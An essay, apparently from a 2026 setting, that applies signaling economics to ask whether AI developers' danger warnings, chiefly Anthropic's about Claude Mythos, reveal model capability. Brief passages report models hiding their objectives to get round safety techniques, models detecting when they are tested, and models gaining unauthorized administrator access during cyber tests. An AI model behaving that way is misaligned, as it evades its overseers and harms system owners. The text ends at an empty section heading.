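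An apparent admission also stops being credible if the seller can tell each buyer what that buyer wants to hear. A public warning reaches everyone at once, which makes this harder, but a developer could still warn the public about its model and reassure corporate clients in private.

### If danger sells

Someone who admits to a fault deserves extra trust only if the admission is bad for them, and company managers sometimes gain from bad news. Rogers and Stocken found that when earnings were hard to predict, companies in industries dominated by a few firms gave gloomier forecasts than companies in more competitive industries. They think gloomy forecasts may discourage new competitors from entering. Miller cites evidence that managers tend to release bad news before they receive stock options and delay good news until afterwards. An option is usually worth more to a manager if the share price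 is low on the day the company grants it.

*Learn to Play the Earnings Game*, a 1997 article, has a similar story about Microsoft. Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer gave stock analysts a grim account of the company's prospects. Lower expectations are easier to beat, so when one of the analysts congratulated them on having "scared the hell out of people", they gave each other a high five.

An admission can also signal something that the speaker cannot prove. *Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures* presents a formal model in which managers can prove their company's current earnings but not its growth prospects. Some managers volunteer relatively poor earnings because this signals better growth ahead. If AI customers respond to danger as investors in the model respond to poor earnings, a danger warning is an indirect boast, and listeners should discount it as they would any other boast.

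Airlines are the standard example of an industry in which danger does not sell. Drawing on research by the historian Richard Popp, Gioino (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this caution in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of hijacking and bombing threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert quoted by Gioino says the disaster persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

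Gioino thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is making the airlines' old mistake by talking so much about safety. She cites polls in which nearly half of American adults under 30 say that AI does more harm than good, and more than three-quarters of Americans say they trust it only rarely or sometimes. Amodei has answered this kind of criticism by saying that people dislike AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised. The polls don't show what caused the distrust, so they can't settle whether Gioino or Amodei is right.

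The comparison with airlines is imperfect because a developer that mentions danger may persuade customers that its model is powerful. An airline gains nothing by mentioning danger, since passengers do not take the risk of a crash as a sign that a plane is fast. Gioino herself says that Amodei's warnings worked on engineers, safety researchers, investors and corporate buyers, who took them as a sign of diligence. Amodei has told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety assures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. The warnings improve these buyers' opinion of both the power and the safety of Anthropic's models, so the buyers do not see them as a concession.

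OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, seems to believe that fear is a poor sales message. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a memo to staff in which she wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and predicted that OpenAI's positive message would win over time. At about the same time, Anthropic was reporting annualized revenue of $30 billion, against OpenAI's latest figure of $25 billion. Dresser said that Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by $8 billion. Even after that deduction, Anthropic's message was not obviously hurting its sales, although its sales may have had nothing to do with the message.

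### Warnings without a launch

It is harder to suspect a warning of being marketing when the speaker has no product to sell. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He can't have written this to promote ChatGPT, which came out about seven years later. He may have had other motives, such as attracting money and talented people to the field, and he helped to found OpenAI at the end of that year. His post was also about a whole technology rather than a model of his own.

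The post is still some evidence that Altman's later warnings were sincere, since he was saying similar things before he had a product. But by 2023, when he signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, he was running a company that sold AI, so listeners had more reason to ask what he stood to gain. Platformer argues that Mythos's ability to find flaws in decades-old software shows that the chief executives were honest about new risks. That ability does suggest they were right about the risks, but it isn't evidence that they were sincere.

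Anonymous employees have different interests from their employer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24, 2026), Mills reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders think the companies should stop training new models entirely, and researchers and employees told her they fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

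On balance, this report looks more like a statement against interest than a launch announcement does, at least in what it says about control. The sources were not promoting a product, and anonymity kept them from winning credit. They were also accusing their own bosses, which a company's marketing department would be unlikely to arrange. But because the sources are unnamed, readers cannot find out what they stand to gain. Some may own shares in their employer, and none will suffer publicly if they exaggerated. They also told Mills that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, which an investor would like to hear.

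The companies' own replies need to be read differently because they are statements by sellers. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", which explicitly presents caution as a sacrifice. Readers have a reason to trust the company's warnings if they accept that description, but not if they think caution is good for business.

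### The interest that listeners see

Listeners are often unsure whether a warning helps or harms the company that issues it, and they can allow for this doubt in their estimates. In the original example, 20% of developers were strong, and 40% of the strong ones warned. Suppose that only 5% of weak developers warn if danger puts customers off, but that 40% do so if danger sells. The table shows how much a listener should believe a warning, depending on how likely they think it is that danger sells:

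| Chance that danger sells, in the listener's view | Share of weak developers the listener expects to warn | Chance that a developer that warns is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 54% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 31% |
| 100% | 40% | 20% |

Even a 10% suspicion removes more than a quarter of the warning's effect, and a listener who is evenly divided should learn little from the warning.

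Rogers and Stocken cite a theoretical result consistent with this. If investors know exactly what a manager wants, they can correct for the bias and lose no information. If they are unsure, they respond less to whatever the manager says. In Rogers and Stocken's own data, investors seem to have corrected for bias only in good news, where the motive to mislead was easier to see.

How persuasive an admission is depends on what the audience believes the speaker stands to gain or lose by it. A bank manager who thinks Anthropic loses customers whenever it talks about danger should find its warnings persuasive evidence of its models' power, while an investor who thinks the same talk raises the company's share price should largely discount them. Both could hear the same words from the same spokesperson, and either could be wrong about how the words affect Anthropic's business.

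## Which costs make a warning informative

The argument's third premise is that a danger warning seems to carry costs. A developer that holds back a model gives up sales, and one that calls its model dangerous may attract regulators. These costs alone don't show that a developer has a powerful model, because one with a weak model may lose much less by issuing the same warning.

### Spence's condition

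In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when a cost conveys information. He considered employers who can see how much education job applicants have, but not how productive they are. Suppose some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and education doesn't change this. Each unit of education costs the less able applicants 1, in money and effort, and the abler ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able applicants would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't get the education. Abler applicants do, because it costs them only 0.75. The employer's assumption that the more educated applicants are abler is therefore correct.

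Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would work. Below 1, the less able would study too, and above 2, nobody would. But if education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was. Spence therefore made it a "critical assumption" that the cost of a signal falls as ability rises. For a developer's warning, the equivalent condition is:

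cost to a strong developer < gain from being thought strong < cost to a weak developer

Economists call an act that meets this condition a costly signal. The name is slightly misleading, because what matters is the cost to a pretender. In principle, a warning could be perfectly informative even if it cost a strong developer nothing, provided that sending it would ruin a weak developer.

### Costs that show intentions

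Spence noted that education might be an informative signal for some jobs and useless for others, since its cost may fall with one kind of ability but not another. Something similar is true of the things AI companies do to show that they are careful. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, studied such acts in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and distinguished four kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
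|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | From the start, whatever happens later | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, instead of now | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset them | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

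*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) traces this scheme to research on international relations, where a standard example is a government that mobilizes its troops in a crisis. Because mobilizing is expensive, other countries can infer that the government is willing to pay to get its way.

CSET was asking how governments and companies can show their intentions, not their capabilities. A developer may be sincerely cautious about a mediocre model. In February 2026, for example, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this followed the company's refusal to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up business to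 keep some limits on how people use its models. It is much weaker evidence of how capable the models are, since a company with weak models and few government contracts could have refused just as firmly and lost less.

Promises have the same weakness. A weak developer gives up almost nothing by pledging to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous, because its models will probably never become that dangerous. Strong developers have more reason to avoid such a pledge or to abandon it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety policy, reports that on February 24, 2026, the company removed its commitment to pause, in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to 1.7 after earlier changes made the policy harder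 to verify. Anthropic's valuation kept rising. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, such as the company's growing sales, but they evidently didn't penalize it much for loosening its commitments.

A large enough prize can also make pretenders willing to bear a cost that would otherwise separate them from honest senders. Patell and Guest discuss a country that wants to reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive country could accept the costs of looking restrained until it had overwhelming power. An AI company preparing to sell shares might likewise accept a considerable cost if looking powerful for a few months would add billions to its valuation.

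### When withholding attracts the wrong developers

The most dramatic way to back up a warning is to withhold the model from the public. Suppose being thought strong is worth $200 million to any developer, perhaps because investors offer it better terms. A weak developer that withholds its model gives up only $10 million, since few people would have bought it, while a strong developer gives up $1 billion.

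If listeners took withholding as proof of strength, the weak developer would gain $200 million and lose $10 million by withholding, so it would withhold. The strong developer would gain $200 million and lose $1 billion, so it would release its model. The cost would therefore deter only the strong developer, but for withholding to prove strength, it would have to deter the weak one. Once listeners noticed this, they would treat withholding as a sign of weakness, and it would no longer bring in the $200 million.

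The figures are invented, but $1 billion isn't a high estimate of what a leading company might give up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so $1 billion is less than six days' revenue.

Two changes can reverse the result. One is for the strong developer to sell restricted access to selected customers, which here brings in $900 million. The other is for someone to punish bluffing. Suppose there is an even chance that a weak developer's bluff comes to light, and that an exposed bluffer loses the $200 million along with another $300 million in lawsuits and canceled contracts. The weak developer can then expect to gain $100 million from its reputation, but to lose $150 million in penalties and $10 million in sales. The table shows what each developer gains or loses by withholding, if listeners believe that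 everyone who withholds is strong:

| | Strong developer | Weak developer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | −$800 million | +$190 million |
| Restricted access only | +$100 million | +$190 million |
| Punishment only | −$800 million | −$60 million |
| Both changes | +$100 million | −$60 million |

Both changes are needed to make the strong developer withhold and the weak one sell openly. With restricted access alone, every developer would want to withhold, so listeners would again think that 20% of them were strong, as in the original example. If that chance of being strong is worth a fifth of $200 million, or $40 million, the strong developer would no longer cover its $100 million cost and would go back to selling openly. With punishment alone, the weak developer has no reason to bluff, but the strong one still loses too much by withholding.

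Even the bottom row overstates what the strong developer gains by withholding its model. Customers who can use a powerful model will soon notice its power, so a strong developer that releases its model may get most of the $200 million anyway. Withholding would then make sense only if restricted sales earned about as much as open ones, or if releasing the model had some other drawback.

A strong developer's model might really do harm. If the developer expected an open release to cost it $1.1 billion in damages, it would withhold the model even if nobody drew any conclusion from that. Real danger therefore makes caution cheaper for a strong developer, but only if the developer has to pay for the harm or cares about it. Weak developers could still imitate this caution for $10 million, so listeners would still need some threat of punishment to deter them.

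### Who bears the cost

Developers bear the cost of forgone sales themselves, but outsiders can easily overestimate it. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card describing the abilities and risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE at the University of Maryland, points out that Anthropic did not intend to release the model to the public. But the company did give a group of technology partners access through a program called Project Glasswing.

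A company can also use a withheld model itself. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's safety report of August 2026, mentions that Anthropic was keeping a model for internal use that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 (a later version of Mythos). A company that uses its best model to write code or do research still gets some return on what it spent on training. Withholding also costs less if the company couldn't have served everyone. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic admitted underestimating how much computing power it would need. When computing power is short, keeping a model off the market leaves more capacity for the models that customers are already paying for.

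Regulation is a more visible cost. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration banned foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban extended to foreign employees of US companies, and Anthropic responded the next day by suspending access for everyone. The government lifted the ban within three weeks. *The Munition in Every Press Release* suggests that Anthropic may have spent two years building the government's case against it by repeatedly telling officials and the public that its models were dangerous.

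If that is right, Anthropic's warnings ended up costing it a lot. They still don't meet Spence's condition, because a developer with a popular model loses far more from such a ban than one with few users. *american government takes down claude fable*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a prediction that other companies would respond by under-reporting what their models can do, or by testing them less so they had nothing to report. The developers with the most alarming results would have the strongest reason to withhold them.

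Broader regulation spreads the cost across an industry. If one developer's warning leads to rules that cost each of ten developers $50 million, the one that issued the warning pays only a tenth of the total. Weak and strong developers may also pay about the same, so the cost wouldn't help anyone tell them apart. A large company may even benefit overall if it can handle the paperwork more easily than its smaller rivals.

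Legal liability for harm would fall mainly on strong developers, since a weak model can't do the harm that the warning describes. This gives a strong developer a reason to withhold a dangerous model, but only up to the amount it can pay. Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. Mowshowitz puts the company's available funds at $131 billion. If its models caused a trillion dollars of damage, the victims and their governments would have to bear most of it. Liability for a false statement, by contrast, falls only on a developer that bluffs, which is the kind of punishment the worked example requires.

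A loss of trust is hard to confine to one company. In its share filing, Anthropic says that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the reputation of the whole industry, even if its own models had no part in it. A frightening warning may similarly reduce public goodwill toward rivals that said nothing. The company that issues the warning may also lose customers, but an established developer has more to lose than an unknown one. The risk of losing trust therefore tends to deter the wrong developers, the established ones, unless people withdraw trust specifically from those whose warnings prove false.

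### Warnings to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement must describe the main risks to investors. The State of AI, a website, argued in September 2026 that existential risk had for years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", but that Anthropic's S-1 would change this because the company's officers and directors would have to sign it.

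Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. It warns that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or give them a high degree of autonomy, and that such systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." The filing also says that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

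The list of risks in Anthropic's filing is unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Mills puts the list at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta.

A company that describes its risks at length in a registration statement loses less than it seems to, even though investors are the people it most wants to impress. Investors can sue if the statement misstates an important fact or leaves out one that it should have contained. If the company has described a danger that later comes about, they will find it harder to argue that the company hid it. Courts also tend to be more forgiving of an optimistic forecast if specific cautions accompany it. The company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to include a risk and seldom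 much reason to omit one.

Signing such statements doesn't take much courage either, since most are vague enough for a weak developer to sign. A long list isn't a reliable sign of a powerful AI model, since the runner-up in Mills's comparison, with 50,400 words, was Quantinuum, a quantum computing company.

The filing is more informative where it reports past events. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. A company that invented such facts would expose itself to lawsuits.

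Readers disagree about how alarming the document is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of stock market listings. Mowshowitz, who went through it closely, thinks it plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Both descriptions seem fair. The wording is extreme for a share prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

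The mildness is relevant to whether seeming dangerous attracts investors. iFeng's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese account of a discussion among TechCrunch editors, reports Kirsten Korosec's view that investors may currently value an AI company more if its models seem more dangerous. If Anthropic had agreed, it might have put extinction closer to the front. But its lawyers may have wanted to avoid estimates that nobody could support, and the founders' letter to investors does connect danger with power. The letter describes AI as harnessing "cognition itself" and adds that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good."

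Anthropic's IPO filing covers the risks to shareholders, as the law requires. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it includes little about the risks to everyone else. So whatever the filing costs Anthropic, a reader can't use the length of its list of risks to judge how much harm Anthropic expects its models to do.

### The bomb and the bomb shelter

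In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Sam Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing". He compared its approach to telling people you have built a bomb and then selling them a bomb shelter.

In terms of the worked example, Altman was describing a developer that recovers the cost of withholding a model by selling restricted access. If he is right, Anthropic sacrificed little by giving its warning, but the warning may still have been informative. His bomb shelter comparison assumes that the dangerous capability is real, and a company without it would struggle to keep selling access once customers had tried the model. His charge therefore weakens the claim that Anthropic was speaking against its own interest more than the claim that Mythos was powerful.

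Altman is also a competitor with a reason to want people to discount Anthropic's warnings, and he has issued plenty of his own. Platformer cites a podcast on which he compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. This makes him an awkward critic, but because he has talked this way for years, he may be well placed to judge how it affects customers.

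Another reply is that fear turned out to be bad for business when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, but the company's eventual losses may differ from what it expected in April. The episode also didn't persuade everyone. On July 1, just after the government lifted the ban, Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) presented one industry insider's view that the warnings were hype designed to help Anthropic corner the market.

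### A warning that cost someone a job

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 comes closer to what Spence had in mind. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, or become his to keep. He had been there four months, not the three years given in Fortune's headline. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

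Quitting is good evidence that a researcher sincerely believes in the danger, because someone who didn't believe in it would lose more by doing the same. Suppose the shares would have been worth $1 million. A researcher who thinks AI is harmless would give up the full million and a good job by leaving. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone by the end of the decade has less reason to value money that will come later, and may be miserable doing the work.

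This evidence isn't conclusive. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to Mills, and some people would give up a lot of money for that kind of attention. Able AI researchers can usually find another job. Coxon also still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which might gain from a scandal at Anthropic or suffer from a panic about the whole industry.

Evan Hubinger, by comparison, backed Coxon in public without leaving Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), also said that it had no plan yet for superintelligence. He took some risk by embarrassing his employer just before it sold shares, but he kept his job. In the TechCrunch discussion that iFeng describes, Anthony Ha drew a similar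 contrast between Coxon, who had sacrificed his career for his opinion, and the executives who often talk about the same risks.

Even so, Coxon's sacrifice is most directly evidence of his beliefs. To infer from it that Anthropic's models are powerful, listeners have to assume that he had seen enough to judge. He had worked with advanced models, and he told Mills it was "just a daily fact" of the job that the models can detect when someone is testing them. But he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that his concern was what competition might lead it to do. People can sincerely hold that concern without having seen an extraordinary model.

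Anthropic couldn't have sent this signal itself, because a spokesperson who warns about a model keeps both salary and shares. Coxon bore the cost himself, and if Serazio is right that such posts also work as advertising, some of the benefit went to the company he had left.

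## Whether outsiders can check the danger

The argument's fourth premise is that a danger warning prompts people to check it, so a developer that invents a danger risks exposure. In the earlier example about withholding, the threat of exposure kept weak developers from bluffing. But people can't always check a claim when they want to.

### When silence gives the answer away

In economics, verifiable disclosure means backing a statement with evidence that others can check. The speaker cannot fake the evidence, but can choose whether to show it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that withholding evidence may not protect a speaker with something to hide, because listeners will draw conclusions from the silence.

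Suppose again that models rate anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that an outside laboratory will certify any model's rating for free. If no developer showed its certificate, customers would estimate 50 for all of them, so every developer above 50 would do better by showing its certificate. Customers would then know that the rest rate between 0 and 50 and estimate 25 for each, so everyone above 25 would show a certificate too. The estimate for the remaining developers keeps halving until only the worst has nothing to gain by showing its certificate. Economists call this process unraveling. Customers end up fully informed, even though every developer is biased and none was forced to disclose its rating.

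If danger is a sign of power and a developer can easily show evidence of it, listeners should be suspicious when the developer warns that its model can break into computers but doesn't demonstrate it.

Unraveling stops early when providing evidence is a burden. If obtaining a certificate is as bad for a developer as a 10-point drop in the customers' estimate, developers below 20 stay silent and customers estimate 10 for them. A developer at exactly 20 is indifferent, because disclosure and silence both leave it with a net 10 points. If the burden is equivalent to 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent, and at 50 points nobody discloses anything. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) lists some of the burdens of publishing verified evidence of danger, such as paying for independent validation and removing sensitive details.

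Evidence that is dangerous to publish causes a worse problem, because the developers with the most to show keep quiet. Suppose certificates are free again, but models above 80 find such serious software flaws that publishing the evidence would help criminals, so their developers don't publish it. Customers know this, and their estimate for any silent developer's model settles at about 43. Developers with models below 43 also keep quiet, because a certificate would lower that estimate. (The silent models from 0 to 43 average about 22 and those from 80 to 100 average 90, so the whole group averages about 43.) A silent developer's model gets the same estimate whether it rates 5 or 95. All the silent developers can say their model is too dangerous to demonstrate, but this is true of only about a third of them.

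Most warnings mix claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied such mixtures using language models as senders and receivers in simulated hiring, insurance claims and used-car sales. Receivers could check some of the claims, at a cost, and senders paid a penalty if a reliable check contradicted them. The senders shifted between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out, depending on what the receiver could verify. The experiment involved language models rather than companies, but it suggests that readers should trust the parts of a warning that somebody could disprove, without treating them as evidence for the rest.

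### What deters a bluff

A weak developer has no reason to bluff if:

chance of exposure × penalty > gain from the bluff

In the earlier example, a successful bluff gained $200 million and exposure cost $500 million, so the chance of exposure must exceed 200/500, or 40%, to deter the bluff. (Withholding the model also cost the bluffer $10 million in sales, which lowers the threshold to 38%.) If the penalty were $1 billion, a 20% chance would be enough. If it were less than $200 million, even certain exposure would not deter the bluff.

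Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, derives much the same condition for AI agents that advertise their skills to one another. Exaggeration is no longer worthwhile once the total cost of keeping it up exceeds the gain.

A vague warning has trouble meeting this condition because nobody can disprove it. The chance of exposure is close to zero, so no realistic penalty is large enough to deter a false one. A company that is about to sell shares also may not care much about an embarrassment two years later.

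Checks need to be accurate as well as frequent, or honest developers will have reason to keep quiet. The strong developer in the earlier example stood to gain $100 million by withholding its model. If there were a 20% chance that outsiders would wrongly conclude it was bluffing, and that mistake would cost it $500 million, the expected loss of $100 million would cancel the gain.

### Who gets to check

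When a developer says its model is too dangerous to release, it is also giving its reason for not letting most people try it. A company that says its car is fast, by contrast, can let anyone drive it. A more alarming claim about a model makes outsiders more eager to test it, but also gives the developer a better reason to refuse. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a skeptic who complained that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself."

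Developers can help outsiders check a danger warning by publishing details about the model, letting chosen partners use it, or submitting it to an independent tester. Published details are useful only if outsiders have the means to check them, for example by examining a flaw the developer has described or by building a similar model, as outsiders did with GPT-2.

Partners can test the model directly. But the developer selects them, often gives them free use of the model, and can leave them out next time. A developer that bluffs to many partners still takes a considerable risk. If each of 50 organizations had only a 1% chance of exposing a bluff, and they acted independently, the chance of at least one exposing it would be 39%, almost the 40% needed above. At 5% each, it would be 92%. The real chance would be lower if partners talked to one another and nobody wanted to be the first to complain.

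An independent tester chooses its own tests and publishes the results whether or not they flatter the developer. A tester of a withheld model is never fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission to use the model. Mittal would like testers to publish enough detail for anyone to rerun the test, so that others don't have to take the verdict on trust. He accepts that this fails for abilities that are expensive to reproduce. It also fails for a model that nobody else can use, so the public has to rely on the tester's reputation.

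### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and exploiting them, for instance to take control of someone else's computer. It described Mythos as a leap forward in these skills and said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to release Mythos generally, because it first needed better safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs.

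Eleven outside organizations joined Project Glasswing as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave model access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use, after which they would have to pay.

On the same day, Anthropic's researchers gave a technical account in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They described a few flaws that programmers had already fixed, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Outsiders with the right skills could check these flaws. The researchers also reported an experiment in which Anthropic's previous model turned web browser flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos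 did so 181 times.

Most of the evidence had to stay secret, however, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

The claim about thousands of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand, and in 89% of them they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports were equally accurate, Mythos had found over a thousand more flaws of the highest severity and thousands in the next category. The contractors' agreement is evidence, but Anthropic had hired them. It also sent them the flaws that looked most serious, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

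Anthropic published hashes of its reports on flaws it could not yet describe. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Anyone who has the document can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the document, and changing a single word produces a different hash. When Anthropic publishes a report, outsiders can therefore confirm that it hasn't altered the report since publishing the hash. It is also harder for Anthropic to quietly drop mistakes because, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), it never removes a hash from its public ledger, even if it later withdraws the finding.

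This partly solves the problem of dangerous evidence, since a developer can commit itself now and show its proof later. But a hash proves only that a particular document existed, not that the flaw is real or serious, or that the model found it without expert help. The wait can also be long. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish details within 135 days of reporting a flaw to whoever was responsible for the software, so that period doesn't begin until Anthropic makes the report.

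### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

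The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also couldn't finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

The institute's tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was better at attacking computers than earlier models. They are stronger evidence than a partner's praise, because the institute used its own exercises and published a failure along with the successes. But they provide little evidence about the thousands of flaws in real software, since the institute prepared the targets.

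Two months later, the research group Epoch AI tried to combine all the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It used about fifteen sets of tests, which mostly measured the ability to exploit flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a major advance in exploiting flaws.

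Outside tests can make a model look weaker than it is, even if everyone is honest. Some people had argued that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and some were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The stronger version also finished the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts.

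Epoch AI analyzed the scores independently, but it took many of them from developers' own reports, and one of the tests that contributed most to Mythos's lead was Anthropic's. Still, much of the lead came from tests by others, including the AI Security Institute, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from Anthropic.

More searching might explain the equally dramatic evidence about finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations had recorded in their software. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline. But the organizations were also searching much harder, partly because Anthropic was paying for it, and 3.6 times as much searching with an older model might have produced a similar total.

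Reports from people who used Mythos were mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it hadn't found entirely new kinds of flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos reported five flaws, but only one was a genuine vulnerability, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

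Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too, so the size of the improvement was unclear. Mythos's main practical advantages were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. The review confirmed Anthropic's claim of a "leap" in exploiting flaws, but left open whether there had also been one in finding them.

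### A public version without the dangerous part

On June 9, two days before Epoch AI published its review, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave its Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Separate AI systems screen Fable users' requests, and a weaker model answers any that concern hacking or certain other sensitive subjects. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

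Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company went from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version in under three months. That speed is consistent both with a skeptic's view that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger in April and with Anthropic's explanation that it had spent the time improving the safeguards. Anthropic had also said in April that it eventually wanted to offer such models widely.

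The release allowed the public to check part of what Anthropic had implied. Customers could test Fable 5 on their own programming or research tasks, so the company could not have bluffed about the model's general ability for long. They could not test its hacking skill, the source of the danger, because the safeguards blocked those requests. In October Anthropic created three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. This allowed more people to test the restricted abilities, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

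No test can show directly that an unrestricted release in April would have done serious harm. Skeptics noted that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos on several tests and that its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. But Epoch AI found that Mythos was much better at exploiting flaws, which weakens the comparison. Epoch AI thought that if everyone had access to such abilities, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This forecast is reasonable, but restricting the release prevented anyone from observing whether it was right. If programmers fix the flaws before criminals can use them, little happens, just as one would expect if the warning had been a false alarm.

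### Counting the fixes

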